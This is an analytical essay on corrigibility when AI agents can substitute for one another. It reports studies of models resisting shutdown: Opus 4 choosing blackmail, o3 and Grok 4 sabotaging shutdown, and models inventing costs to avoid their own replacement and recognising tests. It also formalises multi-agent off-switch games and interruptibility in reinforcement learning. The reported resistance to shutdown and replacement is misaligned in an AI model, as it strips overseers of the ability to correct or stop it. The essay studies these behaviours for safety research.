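The models' written reasoning suggests which premise failed. In a run where the replacement was supposed to have the same priorities, Opus 4 wrote that this "cannot be verified". It then called self-preservation critical and said that after the wipe it could no longer advance its mandate. So it both doubted the substitute and treated its mandate as something it had to carry out itself. In other runs, models barely considered the replacement and argued that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be a mistake. Salib cautions that such reasoning may not accurately reflect what led to the action.

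A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), judges self-preservation in current models only "weakly plausible", based on Anthropic's June tests and one other study. It notes that models sometimes reasoned about the good of the organisation rather than their own interest, and that the harmful act was the only option that preserved the goal. Role-play could also explain the results. Both studies tested only sudden crises, not long-term preparation, so they would have missed an agent that quietly arranged a successor.

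As part of its response to its own findings, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights, the stored numbers that make up a model, of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. A stored model does no work, so the promise doesn't change *q*. It could reduce resistance only in a model that values being able to run again. *How to Count AIs* adds that the promise works only if the stored weights share the goals of the agent facing the stop. If that agent is one conversation with its own task, keeping the weights does not preserve it.

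### Unfinished problems and unclear orders

The mathematics experiments by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research offered the models no substitute, so *q* was close to zero and the formula predicts resistance wherever resisting has little downside. In the first version, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, according to *How to Count AIs*. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, every model that had already resisted did so more.

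*How to Count AIs* takes this last result as a sign that some models extend a self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, because a copy somewhere else would not have finished the list of problems, so the added sentence changed the model's prospects without changing whether the problems would get finished. But the sentence also made the situation more dramatic, and a model may respond to drama without caring whether it keeps running.

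Researchers at Google DeepMind replied with a simpler explanation. They rebuilt the experiment and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight on to the step that shut it down, a stricter standard than Palisade's. The model complied in 7% of runs when it had no advance warning about the shutdown, in 84% when it was warned and told to allow it, and in 100% when the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems and explained how to comply.

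When Gemini did not comply, it usually wrote that it had to finish the problems or at least save its progress. It also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle, in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning and 89% of those with one.

Two further versions of the experiment bear on whether models value continuing to run. In one, the researchers kept the clear instructions and added that the model would be wiped and replaced. All three models in the study complied, as Thorstad also notes. In the other, the researchers returned to the unclear instructions but ordered the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini (a smaller OpenAI model) complied in every run.

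The second version is the closest these experiments come to a reliable substitute. The answers were already in, so stopping the model could not leave any of the task undone, just as if another agent were sure to finish it. An agent with a large *W* would still have had something to lose by being stopped, but none of the three models behaved as if it had. The version with the threat of wiping is less informative about substitutes, because the task was unfinished and nobody else was going to finish it. The models must have complied because they put the instruction first.

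Unclear instructions explain much of the resistance, but probably not all of it. The DeepMind researchers did not test Grok 4, the one model that had often resisted even when told to allow the shutdown. Thorstad reports that it still resisted in 67% of runs after Schlatter and colleagues told it to comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% only when they said the instruction took priority over "literally any other". Grok 4 seems to have given the task great weight, which fits the first premise, that an agent resists for the sake of the task. These results do not show whether it would have accepted shutdown if a substitute had been ready.

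### Models that judge their own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge replacements in scenarios with no threats or secrets. A model saw test scores for an AI system in use and for a candidate that scored better on average, and decided whether to switch. It judged each of 1,000 cases twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. The researchers counted how often it chose to keep the old system in the first role but to switch in the second.

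The rate was above 40% in 13 of 23 models, and ranged from 3.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. The models' excuses also changed with their role. They invented costs of switching when they were the system in use, but dismissed those costs when they were the candidate to replace it.

The candidate would have done the same job, so a model that gave weight only to the job should have given the same answer whether its role was the candidate or the system in use. But the bias shrank as the candidate's lead grew, as one would expect if models also give some weight to the work. As a check, Migliarini and colleagues had models judge the same cases as outsiders. In the most biased models, the outsider's verdict tended to match the candidate's rather than that of the system in use.

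They also varied what the model knew about its successor, using two versions of Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| What the model learned about the successor or the test | Version without extended reasoning | Version with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The successor is a fine-tuned version of the model | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| The researchers will compare its answers with a competitor's | 81.4% | 38.9% |
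| It should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, so a fine-tuned successor is likely to share more of the old model's goals than an unrelated model would. The lower rates in the second row are therefore consistent with the premise about shared goals, but they are equally consistent with a model that values its own running and counts the successor as itself. The figures for the version with extended reasoning are only suggestive because its baseline varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

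When the models played themselves and compared real test results, they again favoured models from their own line. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including some with worse scores. A principal might welcome that, but it suggests deference more than a judgement that the substitute will do the work well.

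More reasoning reduced the bias. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed it in 70% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 38% at its highest. For a substitute to make an agent accept being stopped, the agent has to work out that the substitute will complete its task, and longer reasoning may make that more likely. Longer reasoning also gives a model more chance to notice that it is being tested. Recommending against an upgrade in a role-play has no consequences for the model, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it would act to prevent a real upgrade.

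### Acceptance without a substitute

Training produced the sharpest fall in resistance. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, where Opus 4 reached 96%. The company concluded that its earlier safety training was almost all ordinary chat and had not carried over to models acting as agents.

Training the model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios helped surprisingly little, cutting the rate of misconduct across three such tests from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the same examples to include the model's reasoning about its values cut the rate to 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users on their ethical dilemmas worked just as well, although the model faced no threat in any of them.

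The training seems to have raised *c*, the penalty a model puts on using harmful means, without changing *q*, since it gave the models no better substitute. A high *c* is more useful to a principal than a high *q* because it still restrains the model when the stop covers every agent that could take over the task. However, the tests measured only a few kinds of harmful act, and a model that would never blackmail anyone might still put little penalty on handing its notes to a peer.

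The zero scores may also make the models look safer than they are. Anthropic withheld the full results of these tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it recognised them as tests, according to the system card quoted by software developer Simon Willison. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. That is still far below the rate for Opus 4, so awareness of the test probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement, unless the suppression was incomplete.

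## The off-switch game with several agents

So far the substitute has been a fixed part of the halted agent's surroundings, with a known chance of finishing the task. But a substitute is usually an agent that must also choose between waiting for the human and going ahead without her, and each agent's best choice may depend on what the other does. Agrawal and colleagues extended the off-switch game to cover this case and proved that two agents may both bypass the human even though each would wait for her if the other were off.

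### Moves, values and errors

Each agent controls one action and can act, wait or switch itself off, as in the single-agent game. The agents choose at the same time. The model allows any number of agents, but most of the analysis concerns two.

Let *u*₁ be the value to the human if only agent 1's action happens, and *u*₂ the value if only agent 2's does. If neither happens, the value is 0. If both happen, the value is *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂), where the composition function *f* combines the two separate values into a joint one. For example, *f* might be the sum if the agents cut costs in unrelated departments, or the larger of the two values if they write rival drafts of one letter.

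As before, the agents share the human's goal but don't know the values of *u*₁ and *u*₂. Each agent has its own probability distribution for each value. The two agents may disagree, but each knows what the other believes.

The human knows the values but makes mistakes. She picks an option worth *v* with a probability proportional to *e*^(*v*/β). This is the softmax rule, and β again measures how error-prone she is. At β = 1, she allows a single agent's action 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 95% of the time if it is worth 3. The agents' moves determine which options she has.

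| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | What the human can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Off | Nothing (0) or action 1 (*u*₁) |
| Waits | Acts | Action 2 alone (*u*₂) or both (*f*) |
| Waits | Waits | Nothing, action 1, action 2 or both |
| Acts | Acts | No choice, because both actions happen |

In the second row, agent 1 has deferred to the human, but agent 2 has already acted. The human can still decide whether agent 1 acts too, but she can no longer choose for neither agent to act.

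### Individual and group corrigibility

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would rather wait than act or switch itself off, given that all the other agents are off. This is the single-agent definition applied to one member of a group.

Their definition of corrigibility for groups uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if all agents waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options. They consider only pure equilibria, in which no agent chooses at random.

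Under this definition, a group fails if an agent prefers to switch itself off, even though this takes no power from the human. A group can still pass if there is an equilibrium in which nobody waits, as long as the agents in it are indifferent between acting and waiting.

The results for two agents repeatedly use the single-agent condition for waiting with normally distributed beliefs, |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). It comes from a short calculation. Take an agent with a positive mean μ, whose best alternative to waiting is to act. By waiting it gives up the value *u* whenever the human blocks the action, so its gain from waiting is

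−E[*u* / (1 + *e*^(*u*/β))].

The factor 1/(1 + *e*^(*u*/β)) equals *e*^(−*u*/2β) divided by *e*^(*u*/2β) + *e*^(−*u*/2β). Multiplying a normal distribution by *e*^(−*u*/2β) rescales it and moves its centre down by σ²/(2β). The rest of the expression inside the expectation is *u* divided by a quantity that is the same for *u* and −*u*, so positive and negative values cancel if the new centre is zero, which happens exactly when μ = σ²/(2β). If the mean is higher, the agent would rather act. By symmetry, an agent with a mean below −σ²/(2β) would rather switch itself off.

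With σ = 1 and β = 1, the agent waits if its mean is between −0.5 and 0.5. The examples below use these values unless otherwise stated.

### When values add

If *f* is the sum of the two values, the group is corrigible exactly when each agent is corrigible on its own. Agrawal and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about the shape of the agents' beliefs, and the proof extends to any number of agents.

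The result holds because the softmax rule treats requests with additive values as separate decisions. Suppose both agents wait, action 1 is worth 1 and action 2 is worth −1. The human's four options are worth 0 for both actions, 1 for the first alone, −1 for the second alone and 0 for neither, which gives them weights of 1, 2.72, 0.37 and 1. She lets action 1 happen with probability (1 + 2.72)/5.09, or 73%, just as she would if agent 2 did not exist. Whatever agent 2 does adds the same amount to each of agent 1's three options, so it can't change which option agent 1 prefers. If both agents strictly prefer to wait when alone, both waiting is the only pure equilibrium.

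This covers agents doing unrelated work but not substitutes, because two agents are substitutes exactly when their joint value is less than the sum of their individual values.

### The marginal contribution principle

Suppose agent 2 acts. In the notation of this game, agent 1's marginal contribution is then

*z* = *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) − *u*₂.

Agent 1 adds *z* by acting instead of switching itself off. If it waits, the human chooses between adding *z* and adding nothing. So if agent 2 acts, agent 1 is willing to wait exactly when it would be willing to wait in the single-agent game with *z* in place of *u*₁. Agrawal and colleagues call this the marginal contribution principle.

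Their simplest example adds a constant *c* to the sum, so that *z* = *u*₁ + *c*. If *c* is positive, the agents are complements. An agent with a mean of 0.4 waits when alone, but if *c* is 0.15, its marginal contribution has a mean of 0.55 and it acts. If *c* is negative, the agents are substitutes, and the same formula gives the last two rows of the table.

| Mean of *u*₁ | Constant *c* | Mean of *z* | If agent 2 is off | If agent 2 acts |
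|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.15 | 0.55 | Waits | Acts |
| 0.6 | −0.15 | 0.45 | Acts | Waits |
| −0.4 | −0.15 | −0.55 | Waits | Switches itself off |

So a substitute can make an agent more willing to defer. In the second row, agent 1 is confident enough to bypass the human when it is alone, but once its peer is working, agent 1 has less to add and prefers to ask the human.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the additive result is "knife-edge rather than robust", because any departure from a sum makes it fail for some beliefs. That is correct, but a small departure makes it fail for few beliefs. If *c* is 0.01, only agents with a mean between 0.49 and 0.5 wait when alone but act beside an acting peer. A designer who makes agents' values nearly add up would therefore still get most of the benefit.

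The two-agent analysis leaves out actions that are worth nothing alone and something only together. Agrawal and colleagues report in a footnote that such pairs create no new failure, which is hard to reconcile with their own principle. Suppose both agents are sure the joint result is worth 5. An agent acting alone has no reason to skip waiting for the human, since anything it does is worth 0. But if the other agent acts, it gets 5 by acting and only 4.97 by waiting, because the human would wrongly block it 0.7% of the time. Both agents acting is therefore an equilibrium in which each strictly prefers acting to waiting.

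### Two advertising campaigns

In the paper's main example, a firm has two possible advertising campaigns. A different agent controls each one, and a marketing manager can block either. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, so *f* = 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other agent's to be worth −0.48, each with a standard deviation of 1.

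In each cell below, the first figure is what agent 1 expects and the second is what agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is individually corrigible, because if the other is off, each expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting.

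Yet it is not an equilibrium for both agents to wait. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects slightly more from acting than from waiting (0.41 against 0.39). If agent 1 acts, agent 2 also expects more from acting (0.10 against 0.03), and agent 1 still expects more from acting once agent 2 acts (−0.10 against −0.18). Both agents acting is the only pure equilibrium, but each agent expects less from it than from both waiting (−0.10 against 0.39 for agent 1, and 0.10 against 0.40 for agent 2).

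An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money, so it has a motive to act and make sure that its own campaign gets a share of the budget. Agent 1's marginal contribution is 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂), which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. Under the principle, it would wait only if the mean were at most half the variance, or 0.16. For agent 2, the mean is 0.576 and the limit is 0.36.

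These figures follow from the rule that, while its peer acts, an agent with a share *w* of the budget acts too if the gap between its expectations for the two campaigns is greater than *w*. The gap here is 0.96, which exceeds both shares, 0.4 and 0.6. The agent with the smaller share needs a smaller gap to bypass the manager. Its share multiplies the mean of its marginal contribution by *w* but the variance by *w*², so as the share falls, the uncertainty that would make it defer shrinks faster than the mean.

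Keeping the same composition function but changing the beliefs, Agrawal and colleagues find cases where it is an equilibrium for both agents to act and also an equilibrium for both to wait. The outcome then depends on what each agent expects the other to do. Other cases have no pure equilibrium.

The example relies on each agent keeping its view of both campaigns despite knowing that the other holds the opposite view. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational agents cannot disagree in this way if they have the same prior beliefs and know each other's conclusions. Such a disagreement could occur between agents whose training made each optimistic about its own project, but it is less likely between two copies of one model.

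### When the better of two results counts

Substitutes can bypass the human without any disagreement. Suppose two agents write rival drafts and only the better one counts, so that *f* is the larger of *u*₁ and *u*₂. Both agents believe that the two values are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Agrawal and colleagues say they found failures with this composition function but give no figures for it, so the table below applies their payoff formulas to this case. Each entry is the value that an agent expects, and the table is the same for both agents.

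| The agent's move | Peer acts | Peer waits | Peer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

An agent waits if its peer is off, because waiting is worth 0.21 and acting is worth nothing on average. But if its peer acts, the agent expects 0.56 from acting and 0.46 from waiting. Acting is also slightly better if its peer waits. The only pure equilibrium is therefore for both agents to act.

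The agent has no reason to wait because *z*, the larger of the two values minus *u*₂, can never be negative, since a second draft cannot make the better draft worse. In the single-agent game, the agent waits because the human might stop it from doing harm. Here, once the peer has acted, the human has no harm to prevent and can only block a useful draft by mistake. No amount of uncertainty about the drafts would make the agent prefer to wait, and neither would adding more peers that act.

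Under the agents' beliefs, the human also does better when both act than when both wait (0.56 against 0.45), because she makes so many mistakes at β = 1. If she never made mistakes, both waiting would be worth 0.68 and would be an equilibrium. But when both agents act, she loses the power to stop them, which matters most if their beliefs are wrong.

Other kinds of overlap lead to other choices. Suppose only the worse of the two results counts, as when two agents each change part of a system and either fault can bring it down. An agent whose peer acts then expects −0.56 from acting, −0.10 from waiting and 0 from switching itself off, so it switches itself off. If the average counts instead, *z* is half the difference between the two values and has a mean of zero, so the agent waits. Knowing that two agents are substitutes is therefore not enough for the human to predict whether they will bypass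 her. She also needs to know whether an extra action can do harm when a peer has already acted.

### One job, two agents

Now suppose the two agents are full substitutes, meaning that both would do the same job and agent 1 adds nothing if agent 2 acts. Agent 1 is then willing to wait, because acting, waiting and switching off all give the same result. But its deference changes nothing, because the job gets done whatever the human decides about agent 1. Agent 1 would still appear fully corrigible in a test that recorded only its own behaviour.

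When both agents wait, the human controls the outcome, but the model's prediction of her choice is odd. Suppose the job is worth −1. With one waiting agent, she chooses between 0 and −1 and wrongly allows the job 27% of the time. With two waiting agents, the formula gives her four options: nobody does the job, agent 1 does it, agent 2 does it, or both do. The last three have the same result, but the softmax rule counts each separately, so she wrongly allows the job 52% of the time.

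| Agents waiting to do the same job | Options that lead to the job | Chance that the human wrongly allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 3 | 52% |
| 3 | 7 | 72% |
| 5 | 31 | 92% |

A real supervisor who saw five agents asking to do the same harmful job would probably treat the requests as one question. The increase in the table comes from a known defect of the softmax rule, the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in color, the rule gives each of the three vehicles a probability of one third, so the chance that the commuter takes a bus rises from a half to two thirds.

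Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes this as the main way the rule fails. In his example, a language model chooses among eleven equally valuable answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The rule gives the ten paraphrases a combined 91% of the probability and the other answer 9%. This happens because adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others, which is otherwise an attractive property.

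In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) found that people did not choose as the softmax rule predicts. They asked people to choose a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left one. Another group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The softmax rule predicted that the share choosing left would fall to 23%, but it was 41%. A rule that reduces the weight of similar options predicted no change, and the result was statistically compatible with that. The second group had only 37 people, so the study cannot exclude a small effect of duplicates. The participants were also choosing routes for themselves, not approving requests from agents as supervisors would.

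In the model, the defect can change whether a group counts as corrigible. Suppose the agents think the shared job's value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Having one agent wait is worth 0.21, but having two wait is worth only 0.17, because the second makes the human approve more bad jobs. If its peer waits, an agent therefore prefers to switch itself off, and the pair fails the test for group corrigibility. If the human treated the identical options as one, having both agents wait would be worth 0.21 and would be an equilibrium.

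The result for rival drafts does not depend on the defect. If agent 2 acts, the human has at most two different outcomes to choose from, so the figures of 0.56 and 0.46 stay the same. If both agents wait, allowing both drafts has the same outcome as allowing only the better one. Removing this duplicate option lowers the value of both agents waiting from 0.45 to 0.37, which makes acting even more attractive.

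Pitis recommends a rule called nested logit, which first chooses among groups of similar options and then chooses within a group. If the rule treated options within a group as perfect duplicates, the human in the example would wrongly allow the harmful job 27% of the time, however many agents were waiting to do it. Applications of the multi-agent game to substitutes should include a change like this, because substitutes make overlapping requests.

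### An earlier model with two agents

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, by Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, describes a game with two agents and a human. Each agent can choose either of two ordinary actions or ask the human, who then picks one of the two for it. The agents are unsure which of two payoff tables applies, but the human knows. She picks the best available outcome with probability *p* and the worst one otherwise, and *p* is the same whatever the stakes. Dable-Heath and colleagues call the system corrigible if its only equilibrium is for both agents to ask.

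In their first case, two industrial robots should process different resources but don't know which robot should take which. They get 4 with the right assignment, 1 with the reverse, 3 if both process the first resource, and 2 if both process the second. Suppose the robots think the two assignments are equally likely to be right, and the human is right with probability *p*. Their expected payoff is then 1 + 3*p* if both ask the human, and 2 + 1.5*p* if one asks while the other goes straight to the first resource. So both robots ask if the human is right more than two thirds of the time. Each robot's best action does not depend on what the other does, and both are more willing to ask when the human is more reliable.

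The second case adds a possible conflict. One of the two games is now harmonic, like rock-paper-scissors, so each agent's best action depends entirely on the other's. Dable-Heath and colleagues found a range in which an agent asks more often as the human becomes less reliable. They describe this as counterintuitive and do not fully explain it. It is probably because agents in such games choose at random, each with odds that make the other's options equally good. Changing how much asking is worth to one agent can then alter what the other does. Either way, how often agents defer is a poor guide to how good their supervisor is, as Garber and colleagues also found for a single agent.

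In the third case, the defender can ask the human for advice, and the attacker does not know she is there. She sees the attacker's move before she advises. The results closely follow those of the single-agent game, because only the defender has a human to defer to. If she always picks the worse action, the defender never asks her.

| | Dable-Heath and colleagues (2025) | Agrawal and colleagues (2026) |
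|---|---|---|
| An agent's options | Two actions, or ask | One action, wait, or switch off |
| Human errors | Equally likely whatever is at stake | Rarer when more is at stake |
| Agents' interests | Shared or opposed | Always shared |
| What the agents doubt | Which of two games they are playing | The value of each action |
| Main result | Ranges of beliefs in which agents ask | Conditions under which individual corrigibility carries over to the group |

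The second model is more useful for agents that can substitute for one another because its composition function directly represents the overlap between two agents' work. The first model has no separate measure of overlap, and asking the human in that model leads to one of two actions rather than a stop.

### What changes if the assumptions do

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* lists corrigibility among the properties that a group may lack even when its members have them. Agrawal and colleagues proved that this is possible, but they did not test any AI systems. They use a simple model with a single principal and agents that move at the same time, cannot talk to each other and do not update their beliefs.

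The order of moves can decide the outcome. In the advertising example, suppose agent 1 moves first and agent 2 sees what it does. If agent 1 waits, agent 2 waits too, since it expects 0.40 from waiting and 0.39 from acting. If agent 1 acts, agent 2 acts. Agent 1 therefore expects 0.39 from waiting and −0.10 from acting, so it waits. But if agent 2 moves first, it cannot rely on agent 1 to wait, so it acts and agent 1 acts too. Letting one agent move first therefore restores the manager's control in this example only if that agent is agent 1. It doesn't help with rival drafts, where each agent prefers to act whether its peer acts or waits.

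The same holds for communication. If the advertising agents pooled their opinions and settled halfway, each would expect 0 from both campaigns. With no gap between its expectations, each would be willing to wait even while the other acted. The agents with rival drafts already agree about everything, so talking would not change their choice. Agents that can talk might also mislead each other, as Agrawal and colleagues note, or agree to act together.

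Several principals would probably make matters worse, because if each had her own agents and her own idea of what is valuable, the agents would no longer share one payoff. The additive result holds for any number of agents, but in an earlier version of the paper Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether failures become more or less serious in larger groups when values do not add.

For the present subject, the most important omission is takeover. When the human blocks agent 1 in the model, its action does not happen, and agent 2 can only carry out its own. A small extension shows what changes if a substitute may carry on the blocked action. Suppose this happens with probability *q*. Blocking an action worth *u* then leaves an expected value of *qu* instead of 0, so the human's decision affects only the remaining (1 − *q*)*u*. Putting this into the condition for a single agent gives

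|μ| ≤ (1 − *q*)σ²/(2β).

If a substitute takes over nine times in ten, the highest mean at which the agent still waits for the human falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The human's decision now prevents less harm, and she makes more mistakes because less depends on it. If the human never erred, the agent would still wait at any mean. A ready substitute can therefore make an agent less willing to ask before it acts, even if it also gives the agent less reason to resist being stopped.

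## What agents learn when one of them is interrupted

In the off-switch game, the agents' beliefs stay the same however often the human blocks them. Many real agents, however, can learn from being stopped. If a principal keeps halting one agent during a group's training, that agent may learn to avoid being halted, and its partners may learn to do its work.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. A classic method called Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After each step the agent updates the entry:

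*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and γ sets how much later rewards count. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, if the entry is 5, the reward is 1, and the highest entry in the next state is 10, the new entry is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 9) = 5.5. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes explores by taking a random one.

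### Interrupting a single learner

An interruption is a temporary stop during which the principal overrides the agent's choice of action. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats corrigibility as including the requirement that an interrupted agent not learn to avoid later interruptions.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes therefore earns an average reward of 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to walk out, and the robot learns to stay inside, even though its owner only wanted to keep it out of the rain.

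"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes overriding a robot's actions instead of changing its surroundings. During an interruption, the robot follows a separate policy, such as standing still, and the training record lists the resulting actions as the robot's own choices. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again.

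Q-learning has this property because it estimates the value of actions independently of the policy the agent is currently following. Suppose an agent can stay in one room for a reward of 0.9 per step, or take a route through a second room for 1 per step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. Staying is worth 1.8 in total and the route is worth 2. Suppose someone then interrupts the agent on at least half of its visits to the second room, and it earns nothing on those steps. The route is now worth at most 1.75. Q-learning still values it at 2, because the update uses the best action in the next room even if the agent was not free to take it. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually came next, even if it was forced, so the agent learns to avoid the second room. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own uninterrupted policy.

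The agent also has to keep trying every action in every state, so it cannot obey every interruption while it learns. In one proposed scheme, the probability of obeying after *t* steps is 1 − 1/log *t*. After a million steps, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple test of safe interruptibility. An agent must pass through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being halted, unless it first detours to press a button that disables the interruption. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) reports how four learners behaved on this test. Q-learning and a repaired form of Sarsa did not press the button. Ordinary Sarsa pressed it, as did an evolution strategy, which tries variants of a whole policy and keeps those that earn the most reward. Langlois and Everitt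 also proved that a learner which directly maximises the reward it receives will take interruptions into account.

Ignoring interruptions can lead an agent to damage itself. In another test, the agent could drink whisky that made many of its later actions random. The two learners that left the off switch alone drank it, because they ignored every change to their actions, including changes they had caused themselves.

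### Two cars on a narrow road

Recording an interruption as the agent's own action protects only the interrupted agent's learning. For its partners, the interruption is part of the environment, and they can still learn from it.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car is rewarded for arriving quickly and penalized for getting too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes the wheel and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob never intervenes. His car learns that following too closely brings a small penalty but keeps Adam from braking, so it drives closer than it should, and Adam is afraid to brake even when it snows and he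 needs to slow down.

Adam's car still obeys him, so testing that car alone would reveal no problem. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent would not help, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's.

### A definition for several learners

Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility by whether an agent learns the best policy. With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and they are changing too. Most algorithms come with no guarantee that such a group will settle on good policies, or settle at all. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore ask whether interruptions change the individual steps of learning. They call a system dynamically safely interruptible if it meets two conditions:

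1. The agents can obey a share of interruptions that rises towards 1 and still try every joint action in every state infinitely often. A joint action is the combination of what all the agents do at one step.
2. Given the current Q-values, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new set of Q-values does not depend on how likely the agents are to obey interruptions.

The second condition restricts how each experience changes the estimates but allows interruptions to affect how often each experience occurs. Suppose a group has two equally good ways to divide a task. If the principal often halts one agent, the group gets more practice with the division that relies on the other, and it may settle on that one. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that interruptions can move a group towards one equilibrium in this way, and their definition allows it.

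Their positive result concerns agents that see everyone's actions and keep a Q-value for every joint action. Such a group meets the definition if it explores enough and its update rule does not itself depend on interruptions, as is the case for Q-learning. The reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the joint action, whether or not a person forced one of the actions. In the car example, Bob's car would record braking as an action of Adam's car. It would value keeping its distance by the best joint action available next, in which Adam's car drives on, so the braking would no longer lower that value.

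The drawback of tracking joint actions is the size of the table. For ten agents with five actions each, the table needs almost ten million entries per state, whereas an agent that tracks only its own actions, called an independent learner, needs five. Large groups therefore often use independent learners.

The result fails for independent learners even in a very small game. Agents *a* and *b* each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force *a* to choose 0 and *b* to choose 1. Suppose *b* currently prefers 1 and chooses at random on 20% of the steps when it is not interrupted. Without interruptions, *b* chooses 0 on 10% of steps, so *a* is rewarded 10% of the time that it chooses 0. This rate falls to 5% if *b* is interrupted half the time, and to 1% if *b* is interrupted 90% of the time. Agent *a* therefore learns a different value for the same action in the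 same game, because it cannot tell when *b* is being interrupted.

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by telling every agent at each step whether any agent was interrupted. The agents then learn only from the steps without interruptions. The researchers prove that independent learners trained this way meet both conditions if they explore enough and use an update rule like that of Q-learning.

Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted experience can itself bias learning. For example, if someone deletes every step that leads into a state, the agent will conclude that it can't reach that state. The repair avoids this bias because interruptions in the model depend on the state before the action, not on the action's result. It can still waste a lot of experience. If a principal interrupts each of 20 agents independently on 5% of steps, only 36% of steps have no interruptions and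 can be used for learning.

### A partner that learns the halted agent's part

A small example shows how these results apply to substitution. Each day, agent A gathers the data for a report and agent B writes the text. They share a reward of 10 for a complete report and get nothing for half of one. B can also gather the data itself, but this reduces the shared reward by 4. When the principal halts A, A does nothing.

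| Shared reward | B only writes | B writes and gathers data |
|---|---|---|
| A gathers data | 10 | 6 |
| A does nothing | 0 | 6 |

Suppose B cannot see whether A is working and tracks only its own actions. A works whenever it is free to, except when exploring. If the principal halts A on a share *h* of days, B eventually expects about 10(1 − *h*) from only writing and 6 from doing both jobs. Once *h* passes 0.4, B does better by gathering the data too. At *h* = 0.5, for example, it expects 5 from only writing and 6 from doing both.

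B then gathers the data every day, even when A is working. A's marginal contribution is zero, so training has made B a full substitute for A, and halting A no longer affects the report. A earns 6 whether it works or not, so it has no reason to keep gathering data.

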